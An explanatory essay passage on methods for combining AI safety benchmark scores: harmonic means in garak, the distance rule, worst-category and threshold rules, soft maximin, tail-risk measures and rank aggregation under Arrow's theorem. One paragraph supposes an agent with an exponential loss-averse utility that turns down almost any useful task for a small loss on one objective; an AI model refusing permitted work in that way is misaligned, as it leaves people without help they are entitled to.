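The harmonic mean has more effect on coarse grades. The program garak tests a language model by attacking it with many sets of prompts, and its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how to combine the results into one number. Each test gets two grades from 1 (awful) to 5 (great), one for the pass rate and one for a Z-score, which compares the result with those of other models. The program keeps the lower grade. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in Tier 1, the most important group, and a separate one for Tier 2, and averages the two means, counting Tier 1 twice. Tests in lower tiers get no weight.

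Suppose each tier has ten tests, and a model scores 5 on every test except one in Tier 1, where it scores 1. The harmonic mean for Tier 1 is 3.6, while the ordinary mean is 4.6, and the final score is 4.0. The same failure in Tier 2 would give a final score of 4.5. But if Tier 1 had 50 tests, one failure would lower the final score only to 4.8, so even this stricter average can hide a serious failure among many successes. The garak documentation calls relying on the score instead of the full results a security risk, "without exceptions".

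*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han et al., 2025) combines a model's safety and capability scores with the distance rule, which it chooses over the mean to reward balance. It also considers the root mean square, $\sqrt{(x^2 + y^2)/2}$, which favours lopsided scores. A model with scores of 1 and 0 gets 0.71 under this rule, while a model with 0.6 on both gets 0.6.

The distance rule does not reward balance among safety tasks if the safety score is a plain average. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average over the 57 safety tasks, 0.90, but scored only 0.25 on one that tests whether a model can be made to reveal its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview came second with 0.89. Applying the distance rule directly to the 57 tasks reverses their order, with 0.84 for the OpenAI model and 0.83 for Haiku.

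### The worst category

Scoring by the worst category is the simplest way to rule out compensation. It can also select any Pareto-optimal outcome, provided that all its scores are above zero. Suppose a developer wants the outcome $(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ and scores every version by

$$\min\left(\frac{x_1}{t_1}, \dots, \frac{x_n}{t_n}\right)$$

The desired outcome scores exactly 1. A version with a higher score would have to beat it in every category, which is impossible if the desired outcome is Pareto-optimal.

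The main drawback of using only the worst score is that it loses detail. In the July edition of the AI Safety Index, the worst domain grade is D+ for both Anthropic and OpenAI, D for Google DeepMind, and F for the other six companies. Ranking the companies by their worst grade therefore puts Meta, which has one F, level with Mistral, which has five. In total, 16 of the 36 possible pairs of companies are tied, one pair at the top and the rest among the six at the bottom.

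A method called leximin breaks all of these ties by comparing the tied companies' second-worst grades, then their third-worst, and so on. On the published letter grades, it gives the same order as the index's overall scores, except that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, whose overall scores were almost equal, swap places.

Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 1% in each of 12 categories, and a tester uses 1,000 independent prompts per category. The mean of the 12 observed rates will be close to 1%, but the highest will average about 1.5%, because the rule selects the category whose observed rate was raised most by chance. If AILuminate graded this chatbot by its worst hazard, against a reference of exactly 1%, the chatbot would get a Fair or lower almost two thirds of the time, even though it is as safe as the reference.

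The bias grows with the number of categories and shrinks with the number of prompts. With 3 categories, the worst observed rate would average about 1.3%. With 12 categories and 100 prompts in each, it would average about 2.9%. Worst-category scores from scorecards of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A tester can remove the bias by running new prompts in the category that scored worst and reporting only the new result, although that category may not actually be the worst one.

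When a model is scored by its worst category, that category may just be the one with the hardest test. In the Aymara matrix, models did far worse on privacy and impersonation than on misinformation, so privacy would determine most models' scores under this rule. Dividing each violation rate by a reference system's rate, as AILuminate does for its hazard grades, reduces this problem.

Choosing the version with the lowest worst-topic violation rate can increase total harm, even with perfect measurements. Suppose one version has violation rates of 4% on both privacy and hate, and another has rates of 1% and 5%. If the two topics are equally common and the failures equally harmful, the first version causes a third more harm, but the rule selects it because its worst rate is lower. That choice makes sense only for someone who gives priority to the worst-protected people.

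### Minimum thresholds

A compromise is to set a minimum score for each category and use a weighted sum among the systems that pass:

$$S = \begin{cases} w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n & \text{if } x_i \ge t_i \text{ for every } i \\ \text{fail} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Of the versions (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), only (4, 4) meets a minimum of 3 in each category. A minimum of 5 rules out all three, which is useful if the developer can delay the release but not if it has to choose the best of the three.

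Above the thresholds, a gain in one category can still fully offset a loss in another. If a developer can improve privacy by giving up some safety on hate, and the weights favour the trade, the developer will lower the hate score to the threshold, so the minimum allowed score becomes the system's actual score.

Noise also affects this rule, but the tester can allow for it. With 12 categories and 1,000 prompts in each, a chatbot whose true violation rate is 1% in every category would fail a little under half of all tests if the limit were 1.5% per category, but only about 2% of them if the limit were 2%. With the 2% limit, however, a chatbot whose true rate was 2% in one category and 1% in the others would pass slightly more than half the time. More prompts would reduce both kinds of error.

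### Soft maximin

Soft maximin rules replace the sharp focus on the worst category with a gradual one. One version is

$$M = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{e^{-kx_1} + \dots + e^{-kx_n}}{n}\right)$$

When $k$ is close to 0 this is nearly the mean, and when $k$ is large it is nearly the minimum. For example, (9, 3) scores 5.6 at $k = 0.1$ and 3.7 at $k = 1$, while (5, 5) scores 5 at any $k$, so (9, 3) scores higher only when $k$ is below about 0.24. At $k = 0.05$, the extremes (10, 0) and (0, 10) still score higher than (4, 4). Choosing $k$ is therefore as much a judgement about harm as choosing weights is.

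An AI agent with several objectives can apply the same idea by maximising the sum of $1 - e^{-x_i}$, where $x_i$ is its score on objective $i$ and zero is an acceptable score. As a score falls below zero, further drops of the same size lower the sum by more and more, but raising a score above zero can never add more than 1. A loss of 0.69 on one objective lowers the sum by 1, so no gain on a second objective, however large, could make up for a bigger loss. An agent like this might turn down almost any useful task that caused a small loss on one objective.

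Using $\ln(1 + x_i)$ for gains while keeping the exponential for losses removes the ceiling. A gain of about 4.6 can then make up for a loss of 1, but a loss of 2 requires a gain of nearly 600. An agent using this rule still avoids large losses but can accept small ones when the gain is large enough. The results depend heavily on the units, since measuring a loss in tenths of a point instead of whole points makes it ten times as large inside the exponential.

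### Can one number represent several goals?

In reinforcement learning, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argued that maximising a single reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence, and that this reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations cannot select some of the best compromises, that one number cannot express some priorities at all, and that a system that receives only one number adapts poorly when priorities change.

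The point about compromises holds for weighted sums, but not for every way of combining scores into one number. A developer who wants (4, 4) can use the lower of the two scores as the reward. Any fixed formula for combining scores, linear or not, gives one number that a system could maximise.

For priorities that one number cannot express, Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a lexicographic ordering, in which privacy always comes first and hate only breaks ties. If scores can take any value in a continuous range, no formula can reproduce this ordering. Each privacy score would need its own separate stretch of the number line to hold all the possible hate scores, and there are too many privacy scores for the stretches to fit. Measured scores come in steps, however. If testers count safe responses to 1,000 prompts in each category, then

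$$1001 \times \text{privacy} + \text{hate}$$

puts every pair of results in lexicographic order, and it is a weighted sum.

Rewards that arrive over time are harder to combine. Suppose a chatbot scores (10, 0) in half its conversations and (0, 10) in the other half. The minimum of its average scores is 5, but its minimum score in every conversation is 0. Rewarding each conversation by its minimum score would therefore favor a chatbot that always scores (4, 4), even though the minimum of that chatbot's averages is only 4. To balance its averages, a system needs some record of its earlier scores on each objective, which a reward computed from the current conversation alone doesn't provide.

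The argument about changing priorities is the strongest of the three. A system that learns about each objective separately can adjust quickly if hate becomes more important. If it has only ever received the total, it cannot separate out the part that came from hate. Similarly, readers of a scorecard can apply new weights only if they have all the category scores.

### Averaging the worst cases

Tail-risk measures look at the worst responses instead of the worst category. Let $L$ be the harm of one response, and let $\mathrm{VaR}_{95}$ be the level of harm that only the worst 5% of responses reach. The conditional value at risk is the average harm of those responses:

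$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{95} = \mathrm{E}[L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_{95}]$$

This measure starts from individual responses, so it can detect failures that occur together. In the decision theory section, system A failed on privacy and hate in the same 10% of conversations, and system B failed on each in a different 10%. Counting one unit of harm per failure, both systems have a mean harm of 0.2 per conversation. But each of the worst 5% of A's conversations contains two failures, and each of the worst 5% of B's contains one, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}$ is 2 for A and 1 for B.

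The weakness of $\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}$ is that it ignores everything outside the worst 5% of conversations. A system that does one unit of harm in 5% of conversations gets the same score as one that does one unit in 20%.

In *SHARP* (January 2026), Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson applied the measure to 11 language models, giving each one 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated the responses for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the judges' ratings using the mirror image of soft maximin, which pulls the combined score toward the most severe rating. With their setting, ratings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 combine to 0.5, while their mean is 0.3.

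They then combined the four harms $h_1$ to $h_4$, each between 0 and 1, into

$$L = -\ln(1-h_1) - \ln(1-h_2) - \ln(1-h_3) - \ln(1-h_4)$$

This puts responses in the same order as the geometric mean of $1 - h_i$. The formula adds one term per harm, so it doesn't amplify harms that occur together, although Abhishek and colleagues describe it that way. In the version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, two harms of 0.5 combine to 0.75, which is less than their sum. However, severe harm in any one category does count more than proportionally in $L$.

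According to the paper's abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but the main results contain no such pair. The closest is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with average risks of 0.449 and 0.463 and tail risks of 3.78 and 3.50. Ranking the 11 models by tail risk instead of average risk only swaps those two. On this evidence, the tail measure adds little to the ranking, although it might matter more for models with rarer and more severe failures.

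The ranking also depends on the judges. Two of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were themselves tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. The tail contains only about 45 prompts per model, and the researchers could reliably separate 80% of model pairs. They recommend sorting models into risk tiers or excluding those above a chosen limit, which makes better use of such data than an exact ranking.

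### Combining ranks

A tester who doubts that percentages are comparable across categories can combine rankings instead. One option is mean win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins across all categories and opponents. Another is pairwise majority, which ranks model A above model B if A does better than B in more categories than it does worse.

Both methods ignore the size of differences. If chatbot A is 0.1 percentage points safer than chatbot B on both privacy and self-harm but 20 points less safe on hate, A still wins two categories to one.

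The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any method based only on rankings must have some flaw. With at least three candidates, no method can accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a consistent overall ranking, and also meet three further conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, then A ranks above B.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

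Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tests as voters and models as candidates. In their example, nine tests rank three models. Four tests put them in the order A, B, C, three in the order B, C, A, and two in the order C, A, B. A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7, so A and B tie. The researchers then add a model D, which beats C in seven tests and A in three but never beats B. Now B has 19 wins and A has 16, so B leads, although no test has changed its order of A and B. (The paper prints 17 for A, but the rankings it lists give 16.)

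Pairwise majority avoids this problem because D has no effect on the comparison between A and B. But its results can form a cycle. In the same example, A beats B by six tests to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four, so there is no consistent ranking and no winner.

Both problems occur in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating measures of accuracy, speed and answer length as voters. They found circular results in 51 of the subjects. When they combined ranks instead, adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

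Those counts overstate how common the problem is, because they include any subject where a search found one example. Across all the combinations of models and measures tested, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The result depended on how much the measures conflicted. The ranking was always consistent with three accuracy measures, and 81% of the time with one measure each of accuracy, speed and length.

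Gordienko and colleagues explain this with conditions under which Arrow's theorem no longer rules out a good method. The best known is single-peakedness, which would hold if chatbots could be arranged on a line from most cautious to most permissive, with each category's score falling on either side of a single peak. With an odd number of categories and no ties, pairwise majority then always gives a consistent ranking. Single-peakedness might hold for categories that mainly reflect caution, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but nobody seems to have tested it on a safety scorecard.

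When there is no consistent ranking, the researchers suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had a model that beat every other. In 18 of the remaining 19, the smallest group was smaller than the full set of models.

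Arrow's theorem does not apply to weighted sums of violation rates, because they use more than rankings. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that Arrow's conditions exclude the size of differences, so a gap of 0.0001 counts the same as a gap of 1,000. Zhang and Hardt argue that averages have a similar weakness, because adding random labels to a test can change the overall ranking without changing the order of models on that test. For both averages and rank-based methods, they found that benchmarks whose tests disagreed more were more sensitive to such changes. For harm scores, though, a change of scale can matter, because weights that reflect harm have to change with it.

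Rank-based methods may be harder to game when a scorecard has many categories. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to reach the top of a leaderboard. It proves that this kind of manipulation is NP-hard under the mean win rate, a rank-based method, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection to a scorecard with 12 categories, because a developer could check all 4,096 sets of categories in moments.

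### Leaving the scores separate

A tester can also publish the category scores without combining them. Readers can then rank one system above another only if it is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. This rule can leave most systems unranked when categories conflict, but on the AI Safety Index's letter grades it ranks 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, while the worst-domain rule ranks only 20. Anthropic is at least as good as every other company in all six domains, and OpenAI is at least as good as everyone except Anthropic.

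In one of the five unsettled pairs, Meta has better grades than Z.ai in four domains but a worse one for current harms, so anyone who ranks the two has to decide how much current harms matter. Readers can't tell from the overall scores that this decision was needed. With a profile, readers make the decision themselves, which is a drawback for a buyer with no expertise but an advantage for one whose priorities differ from the tester's.

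### What the rules do about dependence

None of these rules removes a trade-off between the scores a system can achieve. If protecting privacy makes a system worse on hate, a stricter rule leads the developer to choose a more balanced version, which does better in the weaker category but still does worse in the stronger one.

Correlation across systems matters most for rank-based rules. Suppose a scorecard rates chatbots on hate, harassment, and answering harmless requests. If the hate and harassment scores rank all the chatbots in the same order, pairwise majority produces that order, and the third score has no effect. A threshold on the third score would still reject a chatbot that refused too many harmless requests.

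Any rule that starts from category averages cannot capture interaction in value. Systems A and B have the same violation rates, so they get the same mean, geometric mean, minimum and profile. A tester can distinguish them by applying the Choquet integral to each conversation before averaging. A tail measure also distinguishes them, but it would rate A as worse even if A's two failures were two labels for the same injury.

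The worst-category rule has an advantage when categories overlap in what they measure. If a tester splits hate into two categories that always get the same score, neither the minimum nor any comparison between uncombined profiles changes. The mean, the geometric and harmonic means, the distance rule and soft maximin all give hate more influence. The same systems still pass the thresholds, but the weighted sum that ranks those systems counts hate twice unless the tester divides hate's weight between the two categories.
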